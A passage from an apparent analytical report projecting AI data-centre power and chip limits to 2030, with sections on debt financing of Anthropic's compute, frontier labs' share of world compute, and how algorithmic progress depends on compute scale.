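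Epoch AI's ranking of the limits has proved less accurate. A lack of power held back Microsoft in late 2025, but a shortage of processors and memory seems to have been the tighter limit for the largest cloud companies in 2026. The ranking also applied to a single training run, whereas most of the demand now straining chip factories comes from the industry as a whole.

### A projection to 2030

A simple projection shows when the present growth rate would run into the limits. If the computing power sold each year grows 2.5-fold and chips do 1.4 times as much work per watt, the power that each year's new chips need grows by

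**2.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.8 times a year**

The starting point is the capacity added in 2026. Epoch AI's estimates of world capacity rose by about 14 GW by late November, which suggests about 15 GW for the full year, though the true figure could easily be several gigawatts higher or lower.

The power available to new AI sites comes from three assumptions:

1. **On-site plants.** If these double each year from 3 GW of IT capacity at the end of 2026, as in the earlier projection, developers add 3 GW in 2027, 6 GW in 2028, 12 GW in 2029 and 24 GW in 2030. Cooling and losses raise those figures by about 30%.
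2. **The American grid.** Sites that accept cuts of 0.25% a year take up all 76 GW of the room that Norris and colleagues found, spread evenly over four years. That is 19 GW a year.
3. **Other countries.** They keep their 28% share of new AI capacity.

For chips, the projection uses Dylan Patel's estimate that making a gigawatt of AI chips takes about 3.5 of ASML's EUV machines. It assumes that ASML's output rises steadily from 70 machines a year to 100 in 2030, that each machine starts operating the year after delivery, and that every new machine makes only AI chips.

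| Year | New AI capacity if compute sales grow 2.5-fold a year | Power available to new sites | Chips available | New AI capacity if compute sales grow 2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 15 GW | – | 15 GW | 15 GW |
| 2027 | 27 GW | 32 GW | 35 GW | 21 GW |
| 2028 | 48 GW | 37 GW | 57 GW | 31 GW |
| 2029 | 85 GW | 48 GW | 81 GW | 44 GW |
| 2030 | 153 GW | 70 GW | 107 GW | 62 GW |

At the present growth rate, demand passes the available power in 2028 and the available chips in 2029. The chip estimate is generous, because phones, PCs and ordinary servers will need some of the new machines. If AI gets two-thirds of them, chip supply in 2028 is 43 GW and demand passes both limits that year.

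The limits would slow growth without stopping it. If developers build only up to the limits in the power column from 2028, the computing power they add each year would still grow 1.8-fold to 2-fold annually, partly because chips improve. By 2030, their annual additions would be about ten months behind the 2.5-fold trend. The world would end the decade with roughly 230 GW of AI data centres instead of 360 GW.

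### How far the date could move

The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If compute sales grow 2-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, the power needed by new chips grows only 1.4-fold a year, and demand stays below both limits through 2030. This modest slowdown, which Epoch AI cannot yet rule out from its sales data, would delay the date by more than two years.

The timing of the power shortage also depends on the starting figure. Ontiveros and colleagues expected the United States alone to add 21 GW in 2026, though that figure includes ordinary data centres. If demand started at 21 GW, it would reach about 38 GW in 2027, more than the 32 GW of power available, and the shortage would begin a year earlier.

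The supply side is just as uncertain. The estimate leaves out new power plants on the grid and power that owners could free by retiring old chips, but other customers will take some of the 76 GW. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of American AI capacity is a reason not to treat any such ceiling as firm.

The International Energy Agency is much more cautious. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports its outlook, in which demand doubles by 2030 and 93 large sites have a projected capacity of around 50 GW. Even if the doubling starts from today's 44 GW, the industry would add an average of only 11 GW a year until 2030, less than it added in 2026. The outlook's $4 trillion of spending seems to allow for more, since it would pay for 80 to 130 GW at $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, although some of the money will replace old chips.

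### Borrowing for Anthropic's data centres

A developer also has to pay for all this equipment. Campbell Hutcheson's August 2026 study for Epoch AI explains how Anthropic's building programme attracted its nearly $50 billion of debt. Anthropic had announced the programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. The debt has these parts:

| What the debt pays for | Amount | Interest rate | Who covers losses if the tenant stops paying |
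|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU systems, first senior group of lenders | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Broadcom |
| Google TPU systems, second senior group | $24 billion | 5.75% | Broadcom |
| Google TPU systems, junior lenders | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | nobody |
| Five data centres with 1.43 GW of IT capacity | $15.2 billion | 7.75% at Lake Mariner, one of the five | Google, in part |

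Investors led by Apollo-managed funds agreed to lend the money for the TPUs to a company created for the deal, which buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it then covers the senior lenders' remaining losses up to a reported $29 billion.

The data centres are financed in a similar way. Five project companies borrowed the construction money, the cloud company Fluidstack will rent the finished buildings, and Anthropic will pay Fluidstack. Google promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

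The guarantee saves little interest for its size. The junior lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the second senior group, or $660 million a year on $24 billion, and part of that difference exists because senior lenders are also repaid first. Anthropic spent only $433 million on computing in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, but at its recent rate of nearly $40 billion a year, $660 million would cover about six days.

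Lenders arranged much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue jumped to more than $47 billion a year by May 2026. Their willingness to lend before that jump supports Hutcheson's conclusion that financing is not the immediate limit.

This conclusion may not hold through the end of the decade. Investors lent only $4.5 billion for TPUs without a guarantee, and nobody knows what they would have charged to lend the other $30 billion without one. The guarantors also earn money from the same boom, so if demand for AI collapsed, Broadcom and Google could lose sales just as lenders called on their guarantees.

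The guarantees would also have to grow. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 GW of chips by 2028, which would take about $690 billion of debt at the price of the first deal. If Broadcom guaranteed the same proportion of that debt, it would be responsible for around $600 billion, and lenders would have much more reason to doubt that it could pay.

Anthropic is also an unusually attractive borrower, and a study of approved loans can't show how many other companies lenders turned away. Even the richest companies are using up the cash their businesses generate. In June, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, draw on savings or sell shares to keep expanding at the same pace.

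At $30 billion per gigawatt, the 153 GW that the 2.5-fold trend requires in 2030 would cost $4.6 trillion, or about 4% of the world's present economic output. The 70 GW that the power estimate allows would cost $2.1 trillion. Investors might well refuse to provide $4.6 trillion even if utilities and chipmakers could supply all the power and chips. A shortage of power would make a shortage of capital hard to detect, because developers can't spend money on sites they can't open.

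### Why the leading developers could keep growing

Slower growth in the world's compute would not necessarily slow Anthropic and OpenAI immediately, because they use only part of it. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30%. The AI laboratories at Google and Meta used about another 15%. These estimates are rough because only OpenAI had published its total power capacity (1.9 GW).

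The rest has many uses. Google and Meta use a lot of computing power to choose which advertisements and posts to show. Smaller AI companies serve their own models or free ones such as DeepSeek's, and other customers use chips for image generation, biology and robotics. A leading developer can outbid many of these users.

Anthropic has already done so on a large scale, agreeing to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Such competition raises prices. The hourly cost of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first part of 2026.

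You's example shows how long AI companies can increase their compute faster than the world total grows. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% after five.

The two developers' share of the world's AI compute would grow from 20% at the end of 2025 to about 36% at the end of 2027. If the limits bind in 2028, so that the world's compute only doubles each year while theirs keeps quadrupling, they would have 71% at the end of 2028 and would need more than the world's total by the middle of 2029. If the total kept tripling, they would not reach that point until 2031.

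The two developers would have to slow down before they reached 100% of the world's AI compute, because some owners will not sell. Google and Meta own about a third of it, and their advertising businesses earn enough for them to keep many of those chips. If the two developers can get at most 60%, they reach that limit in autumn 2028, less than a year after growth in the total begins to slow. So a shortage that starts in 2028 would probably hold back smaller AI companies first, and the leaders about a year later.

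Once the leaders can no longer gain a larger share of the world's compute, their own compute can grow only as fast as the world's. According to You's calculations, fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips.

### Better algorithms and the compute needed to find them

How quickly AI improves depends on more than computing capacity. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to the growth of model capabilities in recent years.

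His colleague Sam McCandlish gave supporting figures. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That is less than a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

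Vladimir Nesov, replying to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the claim is about "most" models, which need not include the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable.

Small training runs also do not mean that Anthropic needs little compute. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision long used for training. If Anthropic had the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2025, and they ran at 40% of that speed, they could finish a run of 10²⁶ calculations in about three days. Nearly all of the company's compute must therefore go to other work, chiefly serving customers and running experiments. In a shortage, researchers would have to run fewer experiments long before the company became unable to do a final training run.

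How much that would matter depends on whether researchers can find good algorithms with small experiments. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson et al., 2025) divides past algorithmic advances into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. It measures each advance by how many times more compute a model would need to do equally well without it.

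They tested several advances on a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three that work at any scale, including layer normalisation, together had the same effect as 3.5 times more compute. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, had almost no effect at that size. Josephson estimates from the research literature that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is equivalent to 10 to 50 times more compute at large scale. He attributes perhaps 99% of past gains to advances that need a lot of compute.

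The experiment can't establish that percentage by itself, because the team tested only one small model and relied on published work for the largest gains. They also left out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. Reinforcement learning has become much more important since then.

DeepSeek-V3's Chinese developer had limited access to advanced chips, but better algorithms made up for much of the missing hardware. Training the model took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million on faster chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. However, Josephson notes that the most useful of these algorithms work best at large scale, so a company with very little compute might not have discovered their value.

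Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a case in which AI improves its own software very rapidly while the supply of chips stays almost fixed. Past growth in compute makes algorithms look better than they would have on fixed hardware, so forecasts based on past progress are too high. Davidson accepts that many advances need scale but thinks this matters less than it seems.

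Davidson argues that the error is small if companies measure progress every few months or every year. In his invented example, a company triples its training compute in a year and finds that its new algorithms are worth about 3.3 times more compute. Tested at the old scale, the same algorithms would be worth 2.5 times more, so most of the measured gain is real. Real companies have not published the tests needed to show whether their gap is this small, and Davidson asks them to do so.

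Companies also get more useful work from the same hardware. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A developer short of chips could use some of that gain to serve its customers with fewer chips and give the freed chips to its researchers.

The limits projected for 2028 to 2030 are much milder than the fixed supply Davidson considers, since compute would still nearly double each year. Suppose a new algorithm is useful only when researchers have ten times as much compute as today. They would wait two and a half years if compute grew 2.5-fold a year, and about three years and seven months if it grew 1.9-fold. On Josephson's account, shortages would delay the largest advances by a year or so. If Kaplan and McCandlish are right about how much developers can achieve with small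 training runs, the delay to AI progress as a whole would be shorter.
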